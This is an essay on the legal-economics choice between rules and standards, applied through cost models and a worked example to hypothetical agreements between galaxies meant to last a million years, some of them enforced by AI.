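# Rules or Standards for Agreements Meant to Last Millions of Years

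## Fixed definitions, intent clauses and agreements meant to last millions of years

Anyone who drafts a law or a contract has to decide how much of its meaning to settle in advance. The drafter can spell out exactly what each party must do, so that a later judge only has to apply the terms, or can state what the parties want to achieve and leave the judge to work out what that requires when a dispute comes up. Lawyers call the first kind of term a rule and the second a standard. Scholars of legal theory and the economics of law have long studied the choice between them.

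A poor choice between fixed and open terms does limited damage in an agreement of ordinary length. A landlord and tenant who sign a ten-year lease can expect "rent" and "repairs" to mean much the same at the end as at the start, and if something odd happens they can talk. The parties to an agreement meant to last a million years cannot count on either. Researchers who study the long-term future have begun to discuss such agreements, in which parties on different planets or in different galaxies would promise each other how to use their resources. Fixed terms may come to cover the wrong things, while open terms leave a great deal to the enforcer, meaning the court, other institution or AI system that decides whether a party kept a term and acts on that decision.

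### Who settles the content, and when

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by whether their content is decided before or after people act. A law against driving "in excess of 55 miles per hour" is a rule. The legislature has already decided how fast is too fast, so a court only has to find out how fast the car was going. Under a standard, such as a law against driving at an "excessive speed", the court must also decide after the fact whether that speed was excessive for the road and weather.

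A rule is a term whose content the drafter settles before anyone acts under it, leaving the enforcer only questions of fact. A standard is a term whose content the enforcer settles after the parties have acted. Economists call the periods before and after the conduct "ex ante" and "ex post." In either case, somebody has to work out what counts as, for example, driving too fast, and Kaplow's comparison of costs starts from who does that work and how often.

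In an agreement, a rule is written as a fixed definition. The parties specify words, quantities or tests at signing, and the enforcer applies them as written. A standard is written as an intent clause, in which the parties instruct the enforcer to apply a term in the way that achieves their aim. Suppose two parties promise each other not to permit torture. They could write a fixed definition that lists forbidden acts, with thresholds for the severity and duration of pain. With an intent clause, they might write only that neither will permit torture, and that the enforcer should read the word so as to prevent what they meant to prevent. The enforcer still has less freedom than a judge who may ask what is reasonable, because it must follow the parties' aim rather than its own opinion of what would be good.

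Few real terms are purely a rule or purely a standard. Under the 55-mile law, a court may still have to decide whether a driver fleeing a wildfire has a defence. The "excessive speed" law also settles some questions in advance. It covers only speed, so no court can use it to punish a broken tail-light, and every driver knows that 120 miles per hour past a school is too fast. A single phrase can combine both forms, as in "a reasonable share, and at least a tenth", where the parties have settled the minimum and left the rest to the enforcer. A drafter therefore decides how much of each term to settle at signing.

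### Timing is separate from detail

People often say that rules are crude and standards are flexible. That runs together two different things, when the content gets settled and how much detail it has. An example from aviation law helps to pull them apart. The legal scholar Colin Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), imagines a policymaker who wants pilots to retire once the expected harm from accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. Diver offers three ways to write this down:

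- Nobody may pilot a commercial airplane after turning 60. (American regulators had adopted a rule of this kind in 1959.)
- Nobody may pilot a commercial airplane who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- Nobody may pilot a commercial airplane who falls into any category in a long set of tables, which combine age, experience, hours flown, blood pressure, eyesight and many other measurements.

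Diver judges the versions by three qualities. A transparent version uses words with well-defined meanings that everyone concerned shares. An accessible version is easy to apply to a concrete case. A congruent version produces the results that the policymaker wanted. In principle, one could measure all three by asking a sample of people to judge hypothetical pilots. How often their answers match the policymaker's would indicate congruence, how often they match each other would indicate transparency, and how long they take would indicate accessibility. Diver regards such measures as expensive proxies at best, but they show how a version can do well on one quality and poorly on another.

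The age limit is transparent and easy to apply, but it fits its purpose badly. The tables may fit well, but they take a great deal of work in each case. The "unreasonable risk" version is short and looks faithful to the purpose, but readers will disagree about what it means, and applying it honestly may require as many separate inquiries as the tables do. Adding exemptions to the age limit does not help much. Exempting pilots over 60 who are "reasonably healthy" brings back the vagueness, while exempting those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes creates an exact test that has little to do with flying.

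A term is overinclusive when it catches conduct that it should allow, judged by its purpose, and underinclusive when it allows conduct that it should catch. The age limit has both faults. A healthy pilot of 61 loses the job, and a pilot of 57 with failing eyesight keeps it. It is tempting to blame this on the age limit's being a rule, and to conclude that a standard would do better. Kaplow's separation of timing from detail shows the mistake. The pilot law can be simple or complex whichever way the drafter decides the question of timing:

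| | Drafter settles the content in advance | Enforcer settles the content afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Nobody over 60 may fly | "Unreasonable risk", with a tribunal that looks only at age |
| Complex | The tables of risk categories | "Unreasonable risk", with a tribunal that weighs age, health, skill and experience |

Comparing the age limit with the tribunal that weighs everything changes both the timing and the level of detail. The tribunal will sort pilots more accurately, but most of the gain may come from the extra detail, which the tables would also supply. A fair test of timing compares the two entries in one row, where the level of detail is the same. In practice, a tribunal applying a standard can also ground safe pilots and pass dangerous ones because, as Diver points out, vague words are easily misread. A drafter who replaces vague words with exact ones may only be trading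 errors in applying the term for errors in specifying it.

Timing still matters along the bottom row, because the tables can cover only what their drafter foresaw. A tribunal can take account of a disease or medical device that nobody had heard of when the drafter compiled the tables. A legislature can fill such gaps by amending the law, though Diver notes that amendment is costly and that losses build up in the meantime. Parties who cannot amend have a harder problem, and distance alone could prevent parties in different galaxies from amending their agreement.

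### Why anyone would want such an agreement

The usual candidate for a bargain on this scale is a moral trade, in which parties with different values make an exchange that each thinks will make the world better. Toby Ord (2015) illustrates the idea in *Moral Trade* with two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares greatly about animals and somewhat about poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks that animals do not matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and does more good, by their own standards, than the same sacrifice would have achieved alone. Ord's formal definition is broader and covers any trade that differences in moral views make possible. It therefore includes "mixed" cases in which one party gains only a personal benefit, as when Victoria pays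 a stranger to give up meat.

The same logic could apply to whole galaxies. The research organisation Forethought gives an example in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Most people might be content with a pleasant, fairly conventional society in the Milky Way, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible and does not mind where. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, both get nearly everything they want.

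Victoria and Paul can end their deal at any time, and once a year they ask each other how it is going. Parties spread across space would find it much harder to confer. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) considers a federation spanning the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies around our own. Delegates from the edge would need 55 million years to reach a congress at the centre, and its decisions would take as long to travel back. Tomasik concludes that it would be easiest to settle who gets what at the beginning, before the first self-replicating probes leave to colonise other stars. The original wording would then matter a great deal, because the parties would have to live under it with little or no chance to talk again.

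### Whether an agreement could last that long

No human institution has lasted even 10,000 years. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the fullest defence of the idea that agreements could last millions. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed statements of values or goals, and to run institutions that competently pursue them, for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

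Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the web version of the paper, describes how institutions lose their purposes and how they could guard against this. An institution can protect its records from decay by storing many digital copies, because the chance that random damage alters most of them falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Human officials die and their successors want other things, but AI systems need not age. The institution could regularly restart its AI systems from a tested state, or put a hard question to many systems with different experiences and take a majority vote. It could also store whole minds to consult about what the founders meant. An institution that already dominated its world could avoid being overthrown by watching potential rivals closely enough to stop them building comparable forces.

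All of this requires that AGI exist and that its builders solve the alignment problem, that is, learn how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that nobody has yet solved it, but suspect that enough time and effort would solve it. The claim about millions of years also requires a large majority of the world's economic and military powers to agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Even then, a more powerful alien civilisation, the exhaustion of usable resources or some physical event on the scale of the universe could end the institution.

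Within those limits, they claim that such an institution is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They accept that perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution whose goal its founders could not later change. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, goes further in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025). He counts AGI-enforced institutions among several developments that are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now alive, though he is not very confident about this.

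The weakest part of the feasibility argument is the claim that an institution could keep its goals from drifting. Tomasik doubted that complex, constantly learning AI systems could keep their goals intact for billions of years, and expected beliefs and values to diverge among galaxies that do not communicate. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes remedies for such drift, but does not identify and rule out every possible source of it. Its most confident claims are about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, which could stop all progress and so meet nothing new. Parties in two galaxies could hardly start by stopping progress, since someone must first develop the means to travel between them. They would also need a faithful enforcer in each galaxy, because one institution could not supervise both. So the case for an intergalactic agreement is weaker than the case for a lasting institution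 on Earth, but strong enough to make the drafting problem worth working out.

### The bargain between Earl and Andy

The example from here on is a bargain from Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on how to keep order among distant colonies. Earl lives on Earth and Andy lives in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to spend resources on hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy agrees to spend resources running digital copies of Earl's mind.

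The essay doesn't explain why each man doesn't spend his own resources on what he values. An equal swap would gain them nothing if the two places were alike in every way that mattered to them, so the places must differ somehow. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that people may care where things are. Earl might want copies of himself in a second galaxy in case of disaster in the first, and Andy might want some hedonium near humanity's birthplace. Earl's motive also matters for drafting. If he thinks the universe is better for containing more people like him, Andy might serve that aim by improving the copies, but the same improvements could defeat Earl's aim if he wants to go on living as himself. An enforcer who has to follow the parties' aims would need to know which motive Earl had.

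Forethought's essay says nothing about amounts, prohibitions or duration. Those details, in the last three terms below, are invented for the example:

1. Earl runs hedonium, and Andy runs copies of Earl.
2. Each commits a tenth of his usable energy to this.
3. Neither permits torture.
4. The bargain lasts one million years.

Every term leaves the drafter something to decide. The fraction "a tenth" is exact, but how much energy counts as "usable" depends on what technology can capture. The parties could define a copy of Earl by a scan taken at signing, or let an enforcer decide how much a copy may change and still be Earl. They could define "torture" by a list of acts or by an aim. The duration is closest to a pure rule, but the parties still need to agree on a starting date and whose clock to use.

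Forethought sees a similar difficulty in the basic code of law that it would like every colony to live under. A code that covers too much and is too hard to update could block moral and social progress, while bad actors would find loopholes in one that covers too little. Earl and Andy face the same difficulty and have no prospect of correcting a mistake together. In the essay, news that Andy has cheated takes 2 million years to reach Earl, so a one-million-year agreement would end before either of them learned how the other had begun it.

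## Comparing the costs of a rule and a standard

Earl and Andy could precisely define "usable energy" and "torture" when they sign, or they could leave most of that work to whoever enforces the bargain. Both options have costs, and Kaplow's 1992 article shows how to compare those costs. Kaplow wrote about legislatures and the people who live under their laws, and his model is easier to follow in that setting first.

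### The four stages of the model

The legislature first promulgates the law, which means working out its content and publishing it. A rule costs more than a standard at this stage. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of a law against releasing hazardous substances into the water supply. To write a rule, the government has to study which substances are dangerous, and in what amounts, and then list them, whereas a standard can forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave the research for later.

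Next, anyone considering an act decides whether to pay for legal advice. Advice about a rule is cheap because a lawyer can look up the list. Advice about a standard costs more because the lawyer must predict what a court will decide, which may require studying past cases or the chemistry. People buy advice only when they expect it to be worth the price. If the law sets out detailed routes for hazardous cargo, most drivers will never read it and will lose nothing, while firms that carry such cargo every week will learn it thoroughly.

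The person then acts, on advice or a guess, and some of these acts lead to enforcement proceedings. Each proceeding costs more under a standard because the court has to do the research that the legislature put off.

Six quantities are enough to compare the two forms:

- *k* is the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard.
- *c* is the extra cost, for each person, of getting advice about a standard instead of a rule.
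- *e* is the extra cost, for each enforcement proceeding, of applying a standard instead of a rule.
- *n* is the number of people who act. Each acts once, so *n* is also the number of acts.
- *p* is the chance that an act leads to enforcement.
- *I* is the value to each person of being informed, after subtracting the price of learning the rule.

The model assumes that a legislature researching the right content of a law before an act would reach the same answer as a court researching it afterward. The choice between a rule and a standard therefore affects only who looks for the answer, how often they look, and who knows it in time to act on it. This assumption may fail over a million years, because a definition can stop serving its purpose as circumstances change.

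### When a rule is cheaper

The comparison depends on who pays for advice. Kaplow's appendix goes through three cases, at first without precedent, so that every court starts afresh.

Suppose nobody buys advice under either a rule or a standard. People then act on the same guesses under both, so only the costs of writing and enforcement differ. The *n* acts lead to *np* proceedings, each of which costs *e* more under a standard. The rule therefore costs more overall only if *k*, the extra cost of writing it, exceeds *npe*.

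If everybody buys advice under both forms, people again behave the same way under each, because they all know what the law requires. But each person pays *c* more for advice under a standard, so the rule now costs more only if *k* exceeds *nc + npe*.

Sometimes people learn the law when it is a rule but not when it is a standard. Under the standard, they save the price of advice but act on guesses, so some take needless precautions and others do harm they would have avoided had they known the law. This loss is *I* per person, so the rule costs more only if *k* exceeds *nI + npe*. (Here *p* is the same under both forms. If informed people end up in court less often, the rule saves somewhat more.) As long as people bear the full cost of what they do, *I* cannot exceed *c* in this case, because anyone who valued the knowledge at more than *c* would have paid for advice about the standard.

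For illustration, let *k* be 1,000,000, *c* 2, *p* 0.01 and *e* 500, in any unit of cost. One act in 100 leads to a proceeding that costs 500 more under a standard, an average of 5 per act. If everybody buys advice, that adds 2 per act, for a total of 7. The rule therefore becomes cheaper above about 142,857 acts (1,000,000 ÷ 7).

| Who learns the law | Extra cost of a standard | Rule is cheaper above |
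|---|---|---|
| Nobody | *npe* | 200,000 acts |
| People learn a rule but not a standard (taking *I* as 1) | *nI + npe* | 166,667 acts |
| Everybody | *nc + npe* | 142,857 acts |

In each case the answer depends on how often people do what the law governs. The legislature incurs *k* once, while the extra costs of a standard recur with every act. The legal scholar Russell Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, calls the costs of rules front-loaded and those of standards back-loaded. Kaplow's encyclopedia entry contrasts dry-cleaning fluid with chemicals that hardly anyone uses. Thousands of small dry cleaners would each have to research safe disposal if the law did not specify it, so a rule is worth writing. For a rare chemical, most of the situations a rule would have to cover may never come up.

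The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to this frequency. A clear rule may lead many people to comply without any of them going to court. A court may also hear negligence cases every day that have little in common, each about an accident that nobody would have thought to write a rule for.

Kaplow credits Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) with making many of the same points earlier about legal costs and their effect on behaviour. Kaplow's own comparison holds the level of detail fixed, so *k* measures only the cost of doing the work early.

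### What precedent changes

So far, each court in this comparison has had to repeat the work of the court before it, but real courts usually don't. Korobkin imagines a law that requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments, and a court that rules against a landlord who supplied no heat. The law is still a standard if later courts each think the matter through again, even if they happen to agree. But if they simply follow the first decision, the law now contains a rule that an apartment without heat is uninhabitable. It remains a standard for leaking roofs and insects until a court settles those questions too. Kaplow likewise describes precedent as converting a standard into a rule, though perhaps only partially.

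With the figures above, an average of 100 people act before a given question reaches a court. Each pays 2 extra for advice, for a total of 200, and the court then spends an extra 500 on deciding. After that, everyone can look up the answer, so the standard costs an extra 700 per question, whether ten thousand people or ten billion go on to rely on the decision. The rule is therefore cheaper only if the standard would raise more than about 1,429 separate questions. The drafter now has to estimate the number of different questions, since the number of acts hardly matters.

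That calculation understates the cost of the standard, because it assumes that a court can settle a question for everyone at the cost of an ordinary judgment. A decision that will govern a billion later acts deserves more care than one that will govern a single act. If the court does all the research that the legislature would have done, the standard only postpones the cost of writing the rule, and everyone who acts in the meantime goes without guidance. Kaplow finds this delay hard to justify when people can foresee the question years ahead. Waiting can bring more information, but a court often learns little from the one case before it, and a study commissioned at the start might have provided more.

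*Legal Precedent*, by Landes and Posner, treats precedents as a stock of capital that loses value as conditions arise that earlier judges did not foresee, so courts have to keep investing in new ones. A ruling made in Andromeda could not reach Earth before Earl and Andy's bargain ended, so each galaxy would have to build its own stock. If the same questions came up in both, the standard would cost 1,400 per question instead of 700, and the rule would be cheaper if there were more than about 714 questions. The two sets of precedents might also conflict.

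### A frequent term and a rare one

Each man promises to commit a tenth of his usable energy. To show that he is keeping the promise, he has to account for how much energy he could use and how much he spent on the bargain. If both men do this once a year, they will produce 2,000,000 accounts over the million years. Using the same figures, and leaving precedent aside, a standard would cost an extra 14,000,000, compared with 1,000,000 for writing a rule. The parties should therefore define at signing what counts as usable energy, where to measure it and how to treat energy in storage. The rule remains cheaper unless accounts are due less often than once every 14 years.

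The ban on torture raises a rarer question. At some point Andy may build or come across a kind of mind unlike any that existed at signing, and its behaviour may not show clearly whether it is suffering. Suppose this happens 50 times in the two galaxies together and every case goes to the enforcer. Because these cases are hard, suppose also that each one costs an extra 200 for advice and an extra 5,000 for the hearing. The standard then costs only 260,000 more. A rule would do better only if the parties could spend less than that on writing tests for all the kinds of mind that might turn up, most of which never will. They could not write tests for kinds of mind that nobody at signing can imagine, however much they spent.

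A new kind of mind may not stay rare, though. If Andy makes one and then runs a trillion copies, the same question comes up a trillion times. The parties could not sensibly have written the rule at signing, but somebody should settle the question soon after the first copy, before most of the conduct takes place. Kaplow mentions a suitable procedure, in which a party asks for a legal decision before starting an activity. If Andy had to ask his local enforcer before copying an unfamiliar mind, the answer would serve as a rule for all the later copies.

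These examples count only the cost of information. If a mistake could leave a trillion minds in pain, the harm done by people who guess wrong may be far larger than the cost of writing the law or judging cases under it. In Kaplow's terms, *I* would be enormous, and a rule could be justified even for a rare act, provided that someone knew enough to write it.

### Guidance and accuracy

Kaplow points out that a standard doesn't necessarily produce better conduct than a rule, even when the enforcer's judgments are more accurate than the rule. The enforcer judges after the act, and the judgment can improve conduct only as far as people could predict it beforehand.

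Suppose that Andy has 100 ways of running minds to choose from, and that 30 of them cause suffering. The parties could write a fixed list that forbids 25 of the harmful methods and, by mistake, 5 of the 70 harmless ones. If Andy follows the list, he may use 5 harmful methods and has to give up 5 harmless ones. Now suppose that the parties write a standard instead, and that the enforcer never makes a mistake. Andy has to predict the enforcer's decisions, and he gets 70 percent of them right in each group. He then uses 9 harmful methods and gives up 21 harmless ones. Both results are worse than under the faulty list, and a penalty imposed afterwards won't undo the suffering. To match the list, Andy would have to predict correctly for at least about 83 percent of the harmful methods and 93 percent of the harmless ones.

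The example depends on how hard the standard is to predict, and some standards are easy. Korobkin describes a manufacturer who wants to dump a by-product in a landfill near houses. If the law allows "reasonable" dumping, and courts judge that by weighing costs and benefits, the manufacturer may have to study health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives. If courts look only at what other firms in the business do, the manufacturer already knows the answer, and may find the standard cheaper to follow than a complicated rule. In Kaplow's notation, *c* would then be negative. Earl and Andy cannot count on this for most of their terms, because there is no trade in hedonium or copied minds yet, and so no customs for an enforcer to apply.

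People who cannot predict how a standard will be applied may also be too cautious. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow notes that doctors who are unsure what negligence law requires may practise overly defensive medicine, although great uncertainty can also make people take too little care. The legal scholar Eric Posner (1997), in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, expects people to overcomply with standards because they want to look like someone a court would approve of. He borrows an example from the Soviet Union, where the government disliked imported motorcycle helmets as a sign of Western style. It did not ban them but attacked them in the press, and some riders began wearing theirs only at night. Rules have the opposite problem, since people may follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Andy might refuse every improvement to the copies of Earl if the term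 were vague, but look for loopholes if it were exact.

### Whether drafters can supply the numbers

Posner's main objection to Kaplow's model is that a legislature would have to know too much to use it. It would need to know, among other things, the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, the price of legal advice, the harm an accident would do, and the chance of an accident both when people know the law and when they don't. Even then, it would still have to decide what the law should require.

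Posner doubts that an economic model can help a legislature choose between a rule and a standard. He generally accepts the usual defence of such models, which is that they draw attention to the quantities that matter even when nobody can measure them exactly. But this choice is meant to save effort in making law, and working out which form takes less effort is itself work. A legislature could guess instead of commissioning a study, but it would then have to decide whether guessing is good enough. That decision also takes effort, so the same question arises again, without end.

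Posner also argues that a study broad enough to supply every number in the model would teach the legislature what the law should require, so it might as well issue a rule. If the study is narrower, somebody first has to decide how narrow to make it, and the regress begins again. He thinks relying on what legislators already know does not help much, because it is unclear why they would know enough to choose the form of the law but not its content.

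For Earl and Andy, that question has a fairly good answer. They can know that energy accounts will fall due every year without knowing how to count the energy that someone might draw from a black hole. Frequency is often easier to estimate than the right content, and the model's result depends mostly on frequency. They also do not need precise figures. At 150,000 acts, close to the break-even point, a standard costs 1,050,000 and a rule 1,000,000, so choosing the standard by mistake adds only 5 percent. With 2,000,000 accounts, they could overestimate the extra cost of a standard tenfold and still be right to choose the rule. Rough guesses fail when the possible values of a quantity span many orders of magnitude and lie on both sides of the break-even point. The objection therefore holds for the number of unfamiliar minds that Andy might create, which is uncertain in this way.

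Posner also doubts that lawmakers make such calculations in practice. Legislatures mostly copy older statutes, and courts follow earlier cases when the facts are similar enough. He allows that copying could still produce the laws Kaplow would recommend, if legislatures revise the laws that cause visible trouble and other legislatures copy the ones that last. Earl and Andy have nothing comparable to copy, because nobody has carried out a million-year agreement between galaxies, let alone enough of them for the bad drafts to have failed. They therefore need to make Kaplow's estimates more than an ordinary legislature does, even though their estimates will be worse.

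### From legislation to a bargain between two parties

Kaplow's model is about laws that control harmful behaviour. Much of contract law instead supplies background rules that help people make the deals they want, and he says it would need a different analysis. He still expects that there is more to gain from settling the law's content in advance when transactions are frequent. He also observes that parties to private contracts face a similar choice between spelling out many contingencies and leaving their terms open.

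The frequency result carries over, but the drafter has to count new situations as well as acts. In the model, *n* people each act once and each pays for advice, whereas Earl and Andy act repeatedly. Once Andy has learned how his enforcer reads "usable energy", he doesn't have to pay to learn it again the next year. The cost of advice therefore grows with the number of new situations, and only the cost of enforcement grows with the number of acts. For the energy accounts, the extra cost of a standard falls from 14,000,000 to a little over 10,000,000. A rule is still much cheaper, but its advantage now comes almost entirely from enforcement. The result is therefore sensitive to *e*, which could fall if AI systems make judgment cheap.

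The model fits a private bargain better than legislation in one respect. Kaplow notes that regulators may care more about their own costs than about the costs they impose on others. They may therefore choose a standard because other people will bear the cost of working out what it means. Earl and Andy bear the cost of drafting and also of resolving whatever the draft leaves open. But the two of them have to agree on every word, while a legislature can pass a rule by majority vote. Their cost of writing a rule therefore includes haggling, which could exceed the cost of research for a term like "torture".

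Kaplow's remark about background rules suggests a way to reduce that cost. If many pairs of traders made bargains like this one, they could share one published definition of usable energy. Split among 1,000 bargains, a definition that cost 1,000,000 to write would cost each one only 1,000, and the rule would be worth having even for a term that came up a few hundred times. Nobody else could use a definition of what makes something a copy of Earl, so he and Andy would have to pay for that one themselves.

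When an agreement has only two parties, each can also act strategically to influence what a standard will require, a problem that a law for millions of people mostly avoids. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) considers a regulator that does not know the compliance costs of the people it regulates. Under a standard, they act first, and the regulator can learn from what they do before it sets the requirement. This makes standards more attractive when compliance costs are very uncertain and people can adjust cheaply if they have guessed wrong. But anyone who is large relative to the market will act strategically to influence the requirement, which nobody can do under a rule because the requirement is already fixed.

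Andy is the only person in Andromeda bound by the bargain, so he is as large as a party can be. If the enforcer uses Andy's behavior to judge what resources he can spare, Andy has a reason to run the first copies of Earl badly and make good ones seem to need a lot of resources. An enforcer that has to follow the parties' aims might see through this, but it would have nobody else in Andy's position to compare him with.

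The largest difference is whether a mistaken rule can be corrected. Kaplow argues that the prospect of new information is a weak reason for leaving a law vague, because a legislature can set a rule now and revise it later, as legislatures do with tax codes. Earl and Andy cannot revise theirs together within the life of the bargain. If they fix a definition at signing, they have to count the losses from its mistakes for up to a million years, which *k* does not include.

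## Allowing for change over a very long term

Kaplow's comparison assumes that research done before an act and research done after it would give the same answer. That is reasonable for a speed limit that a legislature will review in a few years, but over a million years the right answer can change. Suppose Earl and Andy define usable energy at signing as starlight plus the output of fusion reactors, and 300,000 years later Andy learns to draw energy from spinning black holes. If black holes then supply 99.9% of the energy he uses, a tenth of the "usable energy" in the definition is only 0.01% of his total. An enforcer who studied the matter then would count the black-hole energy, which even careful drafters could have left out of the definition.

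This loss of fit between a term's wording and its purpose, as circumstances change, is called obsolescence.

### Keeping a term up to date

Kaplow argues that lawmakers can decide how easily a law can change separately from whether to make it a rule or a standard. For example, a legislature that ties a fine to a price index has written a rule that keeps up with inflation. Standards are usually thought to be easier to keep current than rules because a court can apply present understanding to each case, but a standard can also become outdated if courts refuse to depart from old precedents.

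Lawmakers could also let anyone argue, in any individual case, that conditions have changed and the old content should no longer apply. Kaplow points out that allowing these arguments costs money and makes the law less certain. If one in 100 of the 2,000,000 energy accounts led to such an argument, and each argument cost 500, Earl and Andy would spend 10,000,000 on arguing. That would use up most of the 13,000,000 that the rule would otherwise save them compared with a standard, after the cost of writing it.

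### Frequent use and rapid change

Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, add change to the kind of cost comparison that Kaplow made. Their lawmaker chooses how specific a law should be, on a scale that runs from a bare standard such as "reasonable care" to a detailed rule. In its simplest form, the problem is to choose the specificity *s* that makes this quantity as large as possible:

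*N* × *V*(*s*, *ω*) − *F*(*s*) − *N* × *C*(*s*)

- *N* is the number of times the law is applied.
- *V* is the value of the law each time. It rises with detail, which gives people clearer guidance, and falls with *ω*, the rate of obsolescence.
- *F* is the cost of writing the law, which rises with detail.
- *C* is the cost of judging one case, which falls with detail.

The lawmaker should keep adding detail until the cost of writing the next piece equals its benefit, in better guidance and cheaper judging, over all *N* uses. Doubling *N* doubles the benefit of each piece but doesn't change the cost of writing it, so laws that are used more often should be more detailed, as Kaplow also found. Fon and Parisi assume that extra detail is worth less when conditions change faster, so laws that will become obsolete sooner should be more general.

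When use and obsolescence increase together, whether more detail is worthwhile depends on which effect is larger. More uses make each piece of detail more valuable, but faster change reduces its value in each use. Fon and Parisi have in mind a fast-growing area of law, where cases multiply while the business they concern keeps changing. Lengthening an agreement has a similar double effect. If Earl and Andy extend their bargain from 1,000 years to a million, they multiply the number of energy accounts by 1,000, but they also allow 1,000 times as long for something to make the definition obsolete. A long term is therefore not a reason to choose either a rule or a standard until someone has estimated the size of both effects.

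Fon and Parisi use their model to show that difficulty in amending terms favours more general ones. In the civil codes of continental Europe, for example, changing one provision often means adjusting many others. Earl and Andy are an extreme case because they cannot amend anything together.

As evidence, Fon and Parisi count the provisions in several codes. The French code of 1804 has 194 on property, the Italian code of 1865 has 278 and the German code of 1900 has 442. They attribute the increase to the end of feudalism, which had left French property law unsettled in 1804. The French code has only 5 provisions on torts (accidents and other wrongs), while a draft European code of 2004 has 62. They attribute the low French count to the new kinds of accident that came with industry.

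These counts are a rough measure of detail, and the explanations came after the fact. The German code has 30 provisions on torts, six times the French number, though it was written when German industry was changing fast. Fon and Parisi call their evidence anecdotal. Their scale also mixes timing with detail, so the model cannot show whether a drafter who fears obsolescence should write simpler terms or leave the content to be decided later.

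### How fast precedents lose their value

Landes and Posner tried to measure how quickly precedents lose value. They sampled 658 decisions, about one in ten of those the US federal courts of appeals issued over some 18 months in 1974 and 1975, and recorded the ages of the cases cited in them. Recent cases would have been common among these citations even if precedents never lost value, because the courts were writing more opinions every year. Landes and Posner therefore divided the citations to each past year by an estimate of the number of opinions written that year, and measured how fast the ratio fell with age. This gives a yearly rate of depreciation if citations are proportional to the number of precedents still worth citing.

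Most of the rates were between 2 and 7 percent a year. For all subjects together, appeals court precedents lost 4.2 percent of their value a year and Supreme Court precedents 3.8 percent. The rate for appeals court precedents was about 12 percent in labour law and 33 percent in civil rights, though some of the estimates for individual subjects come from few cases. By the same method, 67 percent of the appeals court precedents produced from 1949 to 1973 survived into 1974, but only 45 percent of those produced since 1894.

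Landes and Posner expected general precedents, such as a broad principle of accident liability, to last longer than specific ones, such as a rule that railroads must station flagmen at certain crossings. To test this, they assumed that Supreme Court rulings are more general than those of other courts, and found that its rulings depreciated more slowly in 13 of 16 comparisons. This is some support for broad wording in a long agreement, but it is indirect because they did not measure how general any particular ruling was.

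Later studies of other data also show rapid decay. Black and Spriggs (2013), in *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, found that precedents lose between 81 and 85 percent of their citations between their first and twentieth years, which is 9 or 10 percent a year if the decline is steady. Chang and Miller, in *Things Fall Apart*, studied several hundred thousand citations involving state supreme courts and found that citation frequency falls by a roughly constant ratio each year, which is the easiest kind of decline to project forward.

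Citations are an imperfect guide to whether a ruling still serves its purpose. A precedent may be so clear that nobody litigates the point, in which case it is no longer cited but still governs what people do, though Landes and Posner think such cases are rare. Judges may also cite a newer case that merely repeats an old one, instead of the original. And a precedent can lose value because the judges have changed, even if the world has not. So good definitions probably fail at a rate below 4 percent a year, but for a million-year agreement the rate would have to be several hundred thousand times lower than 4 percent.

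### The break rate of a definition

None of these studies has a time horizon as long as a million years. The calculations below are new illustrations that use the same invented costs as the earlier ones.

A definition's break rate, *b*, is the chance per year that a change in circumstances makes it stop serving its purpose. If *b* stays constant, the chance that the definition still serves its purpose after *T* years is exp(−*bT*). For that chance to be at least 90 percent after a million years, *b* can be no more than about one in 9.5 million. On average, the definition serves its purpose for a fraction (1 − exp(−*bT*)) ÷ (*bT*) of the *T* years.

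| Break rate per year | Chance of still fitting after a million years | Average share of the term for which it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9.5 million | 90% | 95% |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | practically zero | 1% |
| 4.2% (appeals court precedents) | practically zero | 0.002% |

A definition with a break rate of one in 10,000 would probably last longer than any institution ever has, but it would fit for only about 1 percent of Earl and Andy's term.

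Nobody could learn from history that a definition breaks rarely enough to last millions of years. Suppose researchers followed 1,000 legal definitions for 200 years each and none broke. That record would still be compatible with a break rate as high as one in 67,000 a year, which would give a definition about a one in three million chance of lasting a million years. The drafter would need some other reason to expect a definition to last, based on its subject matter.

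When the break rate is uncertain, a definition can have a much better chance of lasting than the average rate implies. Suppose Earl thinks the break rate is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in 100 million. The average is about one in 20,000, and at that rate the definition would almost certainly not last. But at the lower rate it would almost certainly last, so its overall chance is close to 50 percent. A drafter who is unsure of the break rate should therefore average the chances of survival, not the rates.

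### When someone can rewrite a broken definition

A definition doesn't have to last a million years if someone can notice when it breaks and write a new one. Earl and Andy cannot do this together, but they could authorise the enforcer in each galaxy to do it. Each new version would cost another 1,000,000 and govern only acts in that enforcer's galaxy until the next break.

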